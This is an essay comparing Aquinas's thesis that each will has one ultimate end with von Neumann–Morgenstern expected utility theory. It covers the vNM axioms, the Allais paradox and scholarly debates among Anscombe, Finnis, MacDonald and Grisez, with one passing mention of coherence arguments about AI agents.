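# Is Aquinas's Ultimate End a von Neumann–Morgenstern Utility Function?

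## The two ideas: Aquinas's ultimate end and von Neumann–Morgenstern utility

In Thomas Aquinas's moral philosophy, a person wills everything else for the sake of the ultimate end, and does not will the ultimate end for the sake of anything further. In decision theory, a von Neumann–Morgenstern (vNM) utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, such that the agent prefers whichever gamble has the higher expected number. Aquinas was a theologian writing about what human life is for. Nearly seven centuries later, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern wanted a sound way to measure how much a person wants one thing compared with another. In both accounts, a single thing unifies a rational agent's many choices, which raises the question of whether they describe the same unity.

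### How Aquinas writes

Aquinas (1225–1274) combined Aristotle's ethics with Christian theology, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Aquinas* explains. He followed Aristotle in judging an act good or bad by whether it helps or hinders a person in reaching happiness, the proper human end. He took from Christian theology the view that complete happiness lies in union with God, which human beings cannot reach by their natural powers.

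Aquinas gives his fullest account of human action in the second part of the *Summa Theologiae*, his survey of theology. In its opening lines (*Prologue to Part 1-2*), he explains that he has written about God and what comes from God, and now turns to the human being as someone who has free choice and is the source of his own works. He begins with the ultimate end because one can judge the character of whatever leads to an end only from the end itself.

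The *Summa* is made up of articles, short treatments of one yes-or-no question each, which all have the same parts. Aquinas opens with objections, which are usually arguments for the answer he will reject. A reader who opens the book at random can easily mistake one of these for his own opinion. Next comes a brief counter-statement ("But contrary to this"), most often a line from an authority such as Augustine or Aristotle, whom he calls simply the Philosopher. He then gives his own view, beginning with the words "I respond", and finishes by replying to the objections one at a time.

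In the first article on the ultimate end, for example, Aquinas asks whether a person acts for the sake of an end. One objection is that people do many things without paying attention to them, as when a man lost in thought moves his foot or strokes his beard. The counter-statement comes from Aristotle's *Physics*. In his response, Aquinas limits "human actions" in the strict sense to those that proceed from a deliberate act of will and of which the person is the master. He argues that every power produces its acts in accord with its object, and that the object of the will is the end and the good, so all human actions must be for the sake of an end. Stroking a beard absent-mindedly involves no deliberation, so it is not a human action in this sense.

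### Will, end and good

Aquinas calls the will a rational appetite. An appetite is a tendency toward something, and he finds appetites throughout nature. Things without awareness tend toward their ends as an arrow flies toward the target an archer aimed it at. Animals perceive particular things as good and pursue them. Humans can also grasp the idea of good in general, so they can judge a particular thing to be good and pursue it because of that judgment. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the will as a native desire for the good as the intellect understands it. The intellect can be wrong, and people often will harmful things, but on this account they always see something good in them.

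An end is what someone acts for. It is the object of the will, as color is the object of sight. One objection in the first article is that an end cannot cause an action, because causes come first and ends come last. Aquinas replies that a person achieves the end last but intends it first. Someone who takes up walking to be healthy becomes healthy after the walks, but the thought of health causes the walking.

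The walks are a means. Aquinas's Latin for means, *quae sunt ad finem*, translates literally as "things that are toward the end". He uses it more broadly than English speakers use "means", to cover the parts of an end as well as the tools for reaching it. A scholar who pursues a science for its own sake still pursues it as one of the goods that make up a complete human good.

For Aquinas, "good" means more than morally good. A thing is good to the extent that it has developed the powers of its kind, so a healthy adult dog is more complete than a puppy, and in that sense better. All things seek their own completion. Reason sets human beings apart, so their completion lies in using reason well.

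### One ultimate end at a time

Ends form chains. A student reads in order to pass an examination, wants to pass in order to qualify as a nurse, and wants to be a nurse for some further reason. Aquinas holds that such a chain must stop at an ultimate end. He also holds that a person's will can have only one ultimate end at a time, a stronger thesis on which the comparison with utility depends. Someone may live for pleasure this year and for riches the next, but cannot live for both at once as two separate ultimate ends. A person can, however, treat several goods together as parts of one complete good. This is how Aquinas interprets the philosophers, reported by Augustine, who named pleasure, tranquility, natural blessings and virtue as the end of human life. His arguments for a single ultimate end rest chiefly on the idea that such an end, as a complete good, must leave nothing further to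 desire.

Aquinas holds that everyone has the same ultimate end in one sense but not in another. Everyone wills complete fulfillment, and this shared concept is the formal end. People disagree about where fulfillment lies, and the particular thing in which someone seeks it, such as wealth or pleasure, is that person's material end. Aquinas compares this with taste, since everyone likes sweetness but some like that of wine best and others that of honey. He still thinks some material ends are better than others. The best sweet thing is the one that a person with the best palate enjoys most, and likewise the most complete good is the one that a person with well-ordered affections desires.

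Aquinas calls that complete good beatitude. He considers riches, power and fame, then bodily goods such as beauty and pleasure, then goods of the soul such as knowledge and virtue, and rejects each because it falls short of complete fulfillment. Only God is perfectly good, so perfect beatitude consists in the vision of God, which no one has in this life.

"End" can also mean either the thing sought or the attainment of it. A miser's end is money in the first sense and having money in the second. Aquinas calls the first *finis cuius* and the second *finis quo*. For Aquinas, the ultimate end of human beings is God in the first sense, and knowing and loving God in the second.

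For Aquinas, a person who knows their end still needs prudence, the virtue of reasoning well about what to do here and now for a good end. Copeland (2022), reviewing a book on Aquinas and economics, contrasts prudence with the view that practical reasoning is merely calculating how to reach one's goals. Prudence also deals with means, but it serves to discern what the end looks like in particular circumstances. For example, a father who wants to be good to his daughter may have to decide whether to help with her homework tonight or let her struggle with it. Part of his question is what being good to her means in this case.

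### Preferences and lotteries

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) presents standard decision theory as a minimal account of rationality. The theory concerns how an agent's preferences should fit together and sets aside which desires are worth having, so a miser and a saint can both meet its requirements.

The basic notion is preference, which is always a comparison between options. Suppose Anna can spend Saturday at the sea, at the museum, or at home. She likes the sea most and home least. The symbol ≽ stands for "the agent likes at least as well as", ≻ for strict preference, and ∼ for indifference. Anna's ranking is sea ≻ museum ≻ home.

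A ranking like this fixes only the order of the numbers assigned to the options. Anna's ranking of the sea first, the museum second and home third can be recorded as 3, 2 and 1, or as 100, 2 and 1. The difference matters when the outcome is uncertain. An even chance of the sea or home averages 2 on the first set of numbers, the same as the museum, but 50.5 on the second, far above it. Anna's ranking gives no reason to use one set rather than the other, so it cannot settle whether she should take that chance over a sure visit to the museum.

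Von Neumann and Morgenstern solved the problem by starting from preferences between gambles and working back to the numbers, as the philosopher Frank Ramsey had done in 1926. A lottery, in their sense, is a set of possible outcomes with a probability attached to each. For example, {sea, 0.5; home, 0.5} is an even chance of the sea or a day at home. A sure thing counts as a lottery with one outcome of probability 1, and a lottery may have other lotteries as its prizes. The theory also assumes that an agent cares only about the overall chances of the final outcomes, so a lottery over lotteries is worth the same to the agent as a simple lottery with the same overall chances.

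### The four axioms

Von Neumann and Morgenstern then placed conditions on an agent's preferences. Authors state these conditions slightly differently, and the version below follows the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022). A, B and C are any lotteries, and p is a probability.

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. | A ≽ B or B ≽ A |
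| Transitivity | An agent who likes A at least as well as B, and B at least as well as C, likes A at least as well as C. | If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C |
| Continuity | When B stands between A and C in the agent's ranking, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. | If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then for some p from 0 to 1, B ∼ {A, p; C, 1 − p} |
| Independence | Mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change which the agent prefers. | For every p above 0 and up to 1, A ≽ B if and only if {A, p; C, 1 − p} ≽ {B, p; C, 1 − p} |

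Completeness requires an agent to have a view about every pair of options, either preferring one or being indifferent, which means finding them equally good. How demanding this is depends on what a preference is. Some economists identify preference with what a person would choose. Completeness then holds automatically, because a person who must choose will choose something. Most philosophers take preference to be a judgment about which option is better, and many of them doubt that rationality requires such a judgment about every pair.

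Transitivity rules out circular rankings. If Anna prefers the sea to the museum and the museum to staying home, she must not prefer staying home to the sea.

Continuity concerns the trade-off between how good an outcome is and how likely it is. Anna may well prefer a 99 percent chance of the sea and a 1 percent chance of the plumber to a sure visit to the museum. If the percentages were reversed, she would choose the museum. Continuity requires that at some probability in between, she is indifferent between the gamble and the museum. This is hardly controversial for a free Saturday, but it becomes controversial when one of the outcomes is death, or some loss that a person would not risk at any odds.

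Independence rests on the idea that a choice between two lotteries should not depend on what they have in common. Suppose Anna's mother tosses a coin. On heads she will come to lunch whatever Anna has planned, and on tails Anna is free to go to the sea or the museum. If Anna prefers the sea to the museum, she should also prefer "lunch on heads, sea on tails" to "lunch on heads, museum on tails", however she feels about lunch with her mother.

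Many people violate the independence axiom in an example that the French economist Maurice Allais devised in the early 1950s, even though the axiom looks hard to deny in the abstract. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, someone draws one of a hundred numbered tickets at random. In the first choice, one option pays $2400 whichever ticket comes up. The other pays nothing on ticket 1, $2500 on tickets 2 to 34, and $2400 on the rest. Many people take the sure $2400. The second choice is the same except that tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing under either option, and here many of the same people switch to the gamble for $2500. But within each choice, tickets 35 to 100 pay the same under both options, and the two choices are identical on the remaining tickets, so independence requires a person to choose alike in both. Decision theorists still disagree about whether the people who switch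 are making a mistake.

### The theorem and the standard gamble

The expected utility of a lottery is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, with each utility multiplied by the probability of that outcome. If a lottery L gives outcomes x₁ to xₙ with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

By the 1944 theorem, if the set of outcomes is finite, an agent's preferences between lotteries satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u, from outcomes to real numbers, such that the agent likes one lottery at least as well as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high. Such an agent chooses as if maximizing expected utility, but the theorem does not imply that the agent ever calculates it.

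Carlsmith (2022) goes through a short version of the proof in *On expected utility*. Its central step is a method for finding the numbers, often called the standard gamble. In Anna's case, we give her best outcome, the sea, the number 1, and her worst, the day at home, the number 0. To find the number for the museum, we offer her a choice between a sure visit there and a lottery with probability p of the sea and 1 − p of staying home, and vary p. If she takes the museum when p is below 0.6, takes the lottery when p is above 0.6, and is indifferent at 0.6, then her utility for the museum is 0.6. Continuity guarantees a point of indifference. Independence and the reduction of compound lotteries ensure that there is only one, because an agent who obeys both always prefers a higher chance of the best outcome.

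Now let a friend offer Anna a lift in an unreliable car. There is a 50 percent chance that they reach the sea, a 30 percent chance that they get only as far as the museum, and a 20 percent chance that the car does not start and she spends the day at home. The expected utility of accepting is

0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.68.

A sure visit to the museum has a utility of 0.6, so she should accept the lift.

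The sum follows from preferences Anna has already revealed. She regards the museum as exactly as good as a 60 percent chance of the sea with the day at home otherwise. By independence, she can substitute that gamble for the museum wherever the museum appears. The lift's 30 percent chance of the museum then becomes an 18 percent chance of the sea and a 12 percent chance of the day at home. Altogether, the lift is worth as much to her as a 68 percent chance of the sea, and the museum as much as a 60 percent chance, so she is comparing two chances of the same prize.

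### What the numbers do and do not mean

The choice of 1 and 0 for the ends of the scale was a convenience. Suppose that someone else describes the same preferences with another function, v, that also yields expected utilities. Anna is indifferent between the museum and the 60 percent gamble, so v must satisfy

v(museum) = 0.6 × v(sea) + 0.4 × v(home).

Once v has values for the sea and the home, Anna's indifference fixes the value for the museum, at six-tenths of the way up from the lower to the higher. The same reasoning holds for any other outcome x between those two, so that

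v(x) = a × u(x) + b, where a = v(sea) − v(home) and b = v(home).

The number a is positive because Anna prefers the sea. So any two vNM utility functions for the same preferences differ only in their zero point and unit. Mathematicians call such a function unique up to positive affine transformation.

Temperature works the same way. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit means multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32. A day at 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as a day at 10, because those temperatures are 68 and 50 in Fahrenheit. If Anna's scale runs from 20 to 30 instead of 0 to 1, the museum is at 26 and the lift at 26.8. She still prefers the lift, and the step from home to museum is still one and a half times the step from museum to sea. But it makes no sense to call the museum 60 percent as good as the sea, since the ratio on the new scale is 26 to 30. Anna's numbers also can't be compared with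 her neighbor's, because two people with identical rankings and points of indifference may differ enormously in how much any of it matters to them.

The numbers also reflect Anna's risk attitude, which is how willing she is to give up a sure outcome for a chance of a better one. In an example from the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a cautious person prefers £100 for certain to a 20 percent chance of £1000, although the gamble pays £200 on average. Economists explain this by supposing that extra money matters less to people the more they have. If nothing has a utility of 0, £100 a utility of 1 and £1000 a utility of 4, the gamble has an expected utility of 0.8, which is less than the utility of the sure £100. The textbook objects that a dislike of risk and a declining interest in money seem to be two different things, yet a vNM function has only one set of numbers to represent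 both.

### Why compare them

Economists had treated people as maximizers long before the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. Von Neumann and Morgenstern begin *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* by seeking an exact description of the individual's endeavor "to obtain a maximum of utility". This partly resembles Aquinas's view, which also presents action as directed to something the agent regards as good.

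According to a review in Public Discourse (2019), Mary Hirschfeld earned a doctorate in economics and then another in moral theology, and her book *Aquinas and the Market* (2018) is the first attempt to integrate the economic model systematically with Aquinas's account of happiness. In an earlier article, *On the Relationship Between Finite and Infinite Goods* (2014), she grants that Aquinas and the economists agree that people act to achieve desirable ends and that their desire is infinite. She disagrees with the economists about how the finite goods of this life relate to the infinite good that people desire.

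Alasdair MacIntyre, a philosopher who came to Aquinas by way of Aristotle, sees more of a conflict. His *Ethics in the Conflicts of Modernity* (2016) follows a section on practical rationality "from the standpoint of the dominant order" with one from a neo-Aristotelian standpoint. Kraut, in a review of the book, reports MacIntyre's view that good practical reasoners direct their actions toward their final end, and that schools should aim at more than turning out "autonomous preference maximizers".

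These critics are targeting the maximizer of economics, who has features that the theorem does not imply. Copeland, for instance, describes this maximizer's preferences as limitless, but Anna's scale stops at 1, the utility of a day at the sea, which is the best thing on it. An objection to the economist's picture of human desire may therefore not apply to the four axioms.

Writing on artificial intelligence gives a further reason for the comparison. Coherence arguments say that an agent who breaks an axiom of expected utility can be led into choices that are worse by its own standards. Some writers, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, have concluded that a sufficiently coherent agent will act as though it had a single consistent utility function. Carlsmith notes that others dispute what, if anything, the theorems behind these arguments imply about advanced AI systems. If Yudkowsky's conclusion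 holds for agents in general, it applies to human beings too, and it begins to resemble Aquinas's claim that every will has one ultimate end.

Whether the two ideas make the same claim depends first on why Aquinas thinks a will has only one ultimate end, since his reasons show what sort of unity he means. It also depends on what kind of thing each is, because an ultimate end is something a person hopes to attain, while a utility function assigns numbers. Aquinas places some goods above others, and if he means lexical priority, so that no amount of a lower good makes up for any loss of a higher one, a single numerical scale may be unable to represent them. Risk raises two questions, one about what Aquinas says of acting under uncertainty and one about whether his view of small risks to the highest good is compatible with the continuity axiom. His account of free choice bears on the completeness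 axiom, since a person may face goods that have no ranking against each other. The last question is whether the agent described by the coherence arguments has a unified will in Aquinas's sense. A will has unity of order when all its ends are subordinate to one, and that could be true of someone who has never measured those ends on a common scale.

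## Why Aquinas holds that a will has one ultimate end

Aquinas argues for a single ultimate end across three articles of the *Summa* question titled *Man's Ultimate End*. He argues in the fourth article that a chain of ends must stop somewhere, in the fifth that one person cannot have several ultimate ends at once, and in the sixth that a person wills everything for the sake of that one end. Modern writers mostly dispute the fifth article, where Aquinas moves from there being some ultimate end to there being only one.

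### Why a chain of ends must stop

A student might want to read only to pass an examination, and want to pass only to become a nurse. Aquinas says that such ends have a *per se* order, meaning that each one moves her only because of the next. If the series went on forever, her desire would have no source, and she would not want to read at all. He models this on Aristotle's argument in the *Physics* that nothing moves without a first mover, just as a stick pushes a stone only if a hand pushes the stick.

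The series has a beginning in two senses. What Aquinas calls the order of intention begins with the ultimate end, because wanting it leads to everything else in the series. Without it, nobody would desire anything, and no intention would ever come to rest. The order of execution begins with the first action to take, such as buying the textbook. If there were no first action, deliberation would go on forever and nobody would begin to act.

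Aquinas allows some infinite series. A man can want to be healthy, want to have that want, and so on without limit. But all these acts of will concern the same end, health, so the series contains no new ends.

How much the argument proves depends on how the ends in a chain are related. A scientist may want the answer to each question both for itself and because it leads to the next question, and she may expect the questions never to run out. Her desire still has a source, because she wants each answer partly for itself. Aquinas could say that her ends do not have a *per se* order, but then his argument does not apply to her. He has shown that anyone who acts for a reason wants something for its own sake, but not that she wants something only for its own sake, still less that all her chains stop at the same end.

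### Why one person cannot have two

Aquinas's main argument in the fifth article is about completeness:

1. Everything seeks its own completion.
2. So what a person wants as an ultimate end, he wants as his own complete good.
3. A complete good leaves nothing outside it for him to want.
4. If he wanted two such goods, each would lie outside the other, and neither would be complete.

Aquinas concludes that nobody can want two separate things at once, each as his complete good. One objection is that many good things are compatible, so a man could live for more than one. Aquinas answers that if a man who lives for pleasure also wants friendship as something separate, then pleasure was not his complete good, even if the two are compatible. Another objection is that a man who settled on pleasure could have settled on riches, so he should be free to add riches now. Aquinas replies that the will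 cannot make opposites true at the same time.

He also argues from nature. Reasoning starts from what people know naturally, without proof, and willing must likewise start from what people desire naturally. Nature tends toward only one thing, and the starting point of willing is the ultimate end, so the ultimate end must be one thing.

Aquinas's remaining argument builds on his earlier argument that a person's end determines the kind, or species, of act he performs. Killing a man to uphold justice and killing him out of anger are the same physical act but belong to different moral species. If particular ends fix the species of acts, he reasons, the ultimate end must fix their genus, the wider class that contains them all. Everything the will can desire belongs, as desirable, to one genus, so there is one ultimate end.

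The argument from kinds looks the weakest. All the dishes on a menu are food, but no single dish is the reason people order the others. The objects of the will may share only the fact that someone sees them as good.

The legal philosopher John Finnis, a sympathetic reader, objects to the argument from nature in *Practical Reasoning, Human Goods and the End of Man* (1985). He accepts that human nature is a unity but calls it a unity in complexity. We know human nature through its capacities, the capacities through their acts, and the acts through their objects. Those objects are for the most part several basic goods, such as life, knowledge and friendship. Finnis concludes that if the last end has the unity of human nature, it must also have the complexity.

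The completeness argument is stronger, because step 4 does follow from step 3. Step 2 is doubtful, since someone may want friendship and music each for its own sake without supposing that either would leave him nothing to desire. Aquinas has ruled out two complete goods, but he still has to show that a person who wants something as an ultimate end wants it as complete.

### How an end works when nobody is thinking of it

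In the sixth article, Aquinas argues that a person wills everything for the sake of his ultimate end. People want whatever they want because they see it as good. If they do not want it as their complete good, they must want it as tending toward that good, since the beginning of a thing always points toward its completion. He adds that the ultimate end moves desire as a first mover moves other things, so lesser goods attract a person only through their connection with it.

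Aquinas holds that people act for their ultimate end even when they joke or play games. He grants that play has no purpose outside itself, but says that it pleases or rests the player, and so serves the player's own good. That good is part of the player's complete good, which is the ultimate end, just as a scholar's knowledge is part of the scholar's complete good.

A harder objection is that people rarely think about their ultimate end. Aquinas replies that the force of their first intention toward that end remains in each later desire, even when they are thinking of something else, just as a traveler need not think of his destination at every step.

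The comparison to a traveler fits many ordinary actions. A woman who trains for years as a surgeon sets her alarm each morning in order to become one, even when she isn't thinking about surgery. But the comparison works because the traveler decided at some point where to go and his steps do take him there. If either condition is missing, it is less clear that the destination explains the walking.

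### One idea of fulfillment, or one thing to seek it in

In the seventh article, Aquinas distinguishes formal from material ends to explain how everyone can share an ultimate end even though some people sin and people lead such different lives. Sinners turn away from the thing in which complete fulfillment really lies, but they still intend complete fulfillment and mistakenly seek it in other things. Ways of life differ because people seek complete fulfillment in different things.

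The distinction also makes the thesis of the fifth article ambiguous. On a formal reading, "a person has one ultimate end at a time" means that he wants everything he wants under the single idea of a life lacking nothing. On a material reading, it means that at any time he seeks that life in one definite thing or set of things, as a glutton seeks it in food. Most of the modern argument about Aquinas's thesis is about which of these he meant.

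### The quantifier-shift objection

Elizabeth Anscombe, in *Intention* (1957), her study of what makes an action intentional, criticizes the Aristotelian proof that a person's actions have a final end. The fault she finds is one that logicians call a quantifier shift. Every chain of ends stops somewhere, but it does not follow that there is one place where all chains stop. Every child has a mother, and it does not follow that one woman is the mother of every child. With *c* for chains and *e* for ends, the mistake is to pass from

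∀c ∃e (c stops at e) to ∃e ∀c (c stops at e).

Anscombe also points out that people sometimes act "for no particular reason", but that there would be no intentional action if that were always their answer. So she agrees with Aquinas that some chains of reasons must exist, but denies that anyone has proved they converge on one end.

Finnis argues that Aristotle did not make this mistake in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. On his reading, Aristotle first says that we do not choose everything for the sake of something further, since desire would then be empty. This means only that each chain of ends stops somewhere, perhaps at honor in one case and pleasure in another. Aristotle then says that *if* there is some one end for whose sake we want the others, that end will be the highest good. Only in a later chapter does he identify this end as *eudaimonia*, usually translated as "happiness". Finnis follows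 Troels Engberg-Pedersen in taking *eudaimonia* here as a purely formal concept. It means a life that lacks nothing and is the point of every choice, whatever that life may contain.

Aristotle asserts that people choose honor, pleasure and other such goods both for their own sake and for the sake of *eudaimonia*, but he gives no argument for this. Finnis takes one from Aquinas. However good a thing is in itself, a person can always ask whether having it, or having some set of things, would be fully satisfactory. No single human good would be. Asking the question also gives each good an added attraction, as a part of whatever would be fully satisfactory.

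This argument does not rely on a quantifier shift, but it also doesn't show that someone who can ask whether a good is enough chose that good for the sake of having enough. A man who goes to a concert for the music can afterwards ask whether a life with music in it is complete, even if a complete life was not among his reasons for going.

Aquinas does not commit the fallacy either. If he had thought the fourth article proved that there is only one ultimate end, he would not have needed three more arguments in the fifth.

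Scott MacDonald, in *Ultimate Ends in Practical Reasoning* (1991), defends Aquinas more fully against Anscombe. He divides Aquinas's position into four claims and restates each more narrowly. His restatements depend on distinguishing a weak ultimate end, which is anything a person wants for its own sake, from a strong one, which would completely fulfill all of a person's rational desires.

| Aquinas's claim | MacDonald's restatement |
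|---|---|
| Each human action is for some end. | Each action that comes from deliberate willing is for some end. |
| Each human action is for some ultimate end. | Each fully rational action is for at least one weak ultimate end. |
| All of one person's actions are for a single ultimate end. | All the actions of a fully rational person are for a single strong ultimate end. |
| All the actions of all people are for a single ultimate end. | All fully rational people share a strong ultimate end that is purely formal. |

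The first claim does not cover things people do "just because", since these do not come from deliberation. That answers Anscombe's point about acting for no reason. To avoid the fallacy, MacDonald argues separately for the third claim. Human beings can think about the good in general as well as about particular goods. A person who wants several things for their own sake can therefore ask how they fit together, which conflict, and which she should give up. By working this out, she forms a conception of the best life for her. If she had two such conceptions at once, they would conflict, and she would not be fully rational.

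On this account, a strong ultimate end can be an aggregate of many things, each of which a person wants for itself, rather than a single item such as pleasure. For example, a mother can love her children both for their own sake and because loving them is part of living well, rather than a means to it.

MacDonald's defense has two drawbacks. The first appears in his example of Albert Schweitzer, who wanted to pursue both science and music and chose science. MacDonald allows that Schweitzer could still see music as worth pursuing for its own sake, but holds that he no longer desired it. The chosen life satisfies all of Schweitzer's desires only because music is no longer one of them. That is an odd description of anyone who gives up music with regret.

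The other drawback of restricting the thesis to fully rational people is that Aquinas writes that a person necessarily wills everything for his ultimate end, and he does not exempt the confused. His examples include gluttons and misers. The restriction makes the thesis a standard for rational action, much like the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so people who fall short of it do not refute it. *A single ultimate end only for "fully rational" agents?* (2001), a reply in the *American Catholic Philosophical Quarterly*, criticizes the restriction as an interpretation of Aquinas.

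### Grisez's four counterexamples

Germain Grisez, a Catholic moral theologian, rejects the thesis outright in *Natural Law, God, Religion, and Human Fulfillment* (2001). He disputes the premise that an ultimate end must leave nothing to be desired. He grants that if the premise is true, nobody can have two ultimate ends at once. So if some people do have two, the premise is false, and he offers four cases of people who do.

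Grisez gives the example of Joe, an eleven-year-old believer who looks forward to heaven. Joe also plays baseball, just because he enjoys it. Nobody has taught him to connect the two, and he has never played baseball for the sake of heaven. Grisez says that while Joe is playing, he has heaven as an ultimate end in the background but is acting on another ultimate end, play.

A politician ultimately cares only about sexual pleasure and high office. He knows that his affairs put his office at risk and tries to hide them. When they come out, he reluctantly gives them up to stay in power. Until then, he was pursuing pleasure and office each for its own sake.

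Susan, a devout Christian, agrees to marry a man before she learns that he is not free to marry. She considers leaving him or giving up her religion, but instead she marries him in a civil ceremony and keeps practicing her faith, hoping to repent one day. She commits herself in a single choice both to living in what she believes is grave sin and to holding on to her hope of salvation.

The last case is believers who deliberately commit venial sins, the minor sins that on Aquinas's view do not turn a person away from God. God cannot be their reason for sinning, but Aquinas holds that all willing has an ultimate end. So they must have an ultimate end besides God.

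In *Aquinas's Ultimate Ends* (2001), MacDonald replied that Joe and the politician have several concrete ends, but that the fifth article is about the formal end. On his interpretation, the single end that a person desires at any given time is "something general and abstract", such as happiness or living well. He cites the distinction in the seventh article as support.

Grisez (2008), in *The True Ultimate End of Human Beings*, bases his reply on the wording of the fifth article. Aquinas denies there that desire can tend toward "two things" as though each were a person's perfect good. The two things must be candidates for the perfect good, so they cannot both be the idea of it. Aquinas also cites gluttons, who live for the pleasures of the belly, and the philosophers who took four goods, from pleasure to virtue, together as one complete good. Neither example would be relevant if he were only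 saying that everyone shares a concept. In his earlier paper, Grisez had added that Aquinas ends by speaking of the will of "this man", as distinct from the human race.

The text favors Grisez. The remark about gluttons appears in the counter-statement, where Aquinas is often only quoting an authority, but the remark about the philosophers appears in one of his own replies. His later discussion of sin also supports Grisez. In *Mortal Sin and Venial Sin*, he writes that an idle conversation, normally a trivial fault, becomes a grave one if someone fixes his ultimate end in it. He also warns that a person who commits many small sins may come to want them so much that he fixes his end in them. Nobody can fix a merely formal end in a conversation, so Aquinas is talking about what a person actually lives for, which he thinks can change through habit.

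Another critic, W. H. Marshner, took a middle position: a person can have only one ideal package of goods at a time but may pursue several arrangements for getting it. The package and the arrangements are ends in different senses, just as an animal and its diet are healthy in different senses. Grisez objects that Aquinas draws no such distinction. The nearest one in Aquinas is between the end as the thing sought and the end as its attainment, and a person intends both in the same act. A miser, for example, does not aim at money and separately at having it.

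Although Grisez rejected these readings, he came to accept that Aquinas could handle three of the cases, because Aquinas allows an ultimate end to be a set of goods. Joe's ultimate end could then be God together with the innocent things he enjoys, because he mistakenly but blamelessly supposes that God alone would not satisfy him. The politician's would be power and pleasure, and Susan's would be God and her marriage.

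This concession may be too generous. We can list everything a person wants for its own sake and call the list his one ultimate end. If that is enough, no life could count against the thesis. But the philosophers Aquinas mentions also regarded their four goods as parts of a single good life. Joe has never thought about baseball and heaven together. The politician has no view of how his two pursuits belong in one life, and hopes only that they will not conflict.

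### Habitual and actual ordering

In the case of venial sin, Aquinas cannot reply that a person's ultimate end is a set made up of God and whatever the person sought by sinning. He holds that people who sin venially can still love God as their ultimate end, and that God alone is the true one.

Aquinas distinguishes mortal from venial sin by their effect on a person's ordering toward the ultimate end. A mortal sin, such as murder or blasphemy, destroys this ordering, and only God can repair it. A venial sin, such as idle talk or too much laughter, is a disorder in the means that leaves the ordering intact, and no number of venial sins adds up to a mortal one. One objection is that every sin seems to be mortal, because Saint Paul commanded Christians to do everything for the glory of God, and nobody sins for the glory of God.

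His answer depends on two ways of ordering something to an end. A person orders an act *actually* when he directs that very act to the end. He is ordered to the end *habitually* when he has a standing commitment to it that lasts even when he is not acting on it, as a man still loves his wife while he is asleep. According to Aquinas, a person fulfills Paul's command if he habitually refers himself and all that belongs to him to God. Someone who sins venially does not actually order that act to God's glory, but he can still be habitually ordered to God. He uses a passing good without making it his end.

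Grisez thinks this leaves the main question unanswered. He argues that an end someone holds habitually can explain an action only if it is the real reason for that action. He gives the example of Miriam, who decided at seventeen to live for God's kingdom and later chose marriage and motherhood as her way of doing so. When she goes out for groceries, she thinks about dinner, but she is still going for the sake of the kingdom, because that is why she took on a family to feed.

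Then her unmarried twin sister has an abortion that goes wrong and needs emergency surgery. The sister tells Miriam the truth and their mother a false story. When their mother becomes suspicious and presses Miriam by email, Miriam replies that she doesn't know what is going on. She believes that the lie is a venial sin and that God will not be pleased, but she wants to keep her mother from confronting her sister, who would then be angry with Miriam. Her final reason for lying is to protect her relationship with her sister. She does not do this for the sake of the kingdom, so Grisez concludes that in lying she has a second ultimate end.

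One critic, Fulvio Di Blasi, responded that people who sin venially never think that God is not their ultimate end, and that their search for happiness merely becomes disordered. That may fairly describe how it feels, but Grisez is right that Di Blasi assumes the point in dispute, which is whether such people also have another end.

On the way to the shop, Miriam is like the traveler who walks to Rome without thinking of Rome. When she lies, she is more like a traveler who leaves the road to see a friend. He has not given up on Rome, and he will go back to the road, but he is not seeing his friend in order to get there. Habitual ordering explains how he can still be on his way to Rome, but not how he makes the detour for the sake of getting there. Aquinas's claim in the sixth article requires that too, because it says that a person wills *everything* for the sake of the ultimate end.

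### What each reading asserts

On the formal reading, Miriam's lie is consistent with the thesis, because she lies to protect something she sees as good, and so as part of a life that would lack nothing. According to Grisez, the Renaissance commentator Cajetan read Aquinas's sixth article this way, as saying that people will whatever they will under the idea of what completes them. The thesis is then nearly true by definition, because anything in which a person sees some good will count as part of what would fulfill him. It excludes little beyond a person who deliberately pursues something in which he sees no good. It also doesn't help people choose, since the idea of complete fulfillment does not by itself rank a day at the sea above a day at the museum.

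A von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function is likewise compatible with almost any tastes, but having one is a more demanding condition. People who switch to the gamble in Allais's example violate the independence axiom, so no such function fits their choices, but they still seek their own fulfillment.

The material reading is a strong claim about how people live. On this reading, each person, at any time, seeks complete fulfillment in some definite good or set of goods, and acts deliberately only for its sake. Some lives do look like this, and Aquinas's own may have been one. He entered the abbey of Monte Cassino before he was six, and Grisez suggests that he generalized from an unusually well-organized life and overlooked how disorganized most lives are. Grisez himself thinks that people have far more desires than they can ever satisfy, and that they can take something as an ultimate end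 without expecting it to fulfill all of them.

A person can also have a utility function without having a single material end. Suppose the politician always knows how much risk to his office he would accept for an affair, and his preferences between such risks satisfy the four axioms. Then one function represents all his choices, even if power and pleasure remain separate ends he lives for.

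## An object to be attained and a number attached to outcomes

The politician who lives for both power and pleasure can have a single utility function because a utility function is a different kind of thing from an end. An end, such as power, is something he wants and may get, whereas a utility function is a rule that assigns a number to each outcome. His choices can fit that rule all his life even if he never hears of it. An end and a utility function could still be closely connected if the numbers measured how near each outcome comes to what he ultimately wants.

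### The thing sought and the having of it

In the last article of *Man's Ultimate End*, Aquinas distinguishes the end as thing (*finis cuius*) from the end as attainment (*finis quo*), and he applies the distinction to a falling body as well as to a miser. In medieval physics, a stone falls because it tends toward a lower place, so its end is the lower place in the first sense and being there in the second.

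Aquinas uses the distinction to settle whether other creatures share the human ultimate end. He answers that God is the end of everything that exists, if "end" means the thing attained. But human beings attain this end by knowing and loving God, which stones and dogs cannot do. A stone attains it only by resembling God in existing, and a dog by resembling God in living and perceiving as well.

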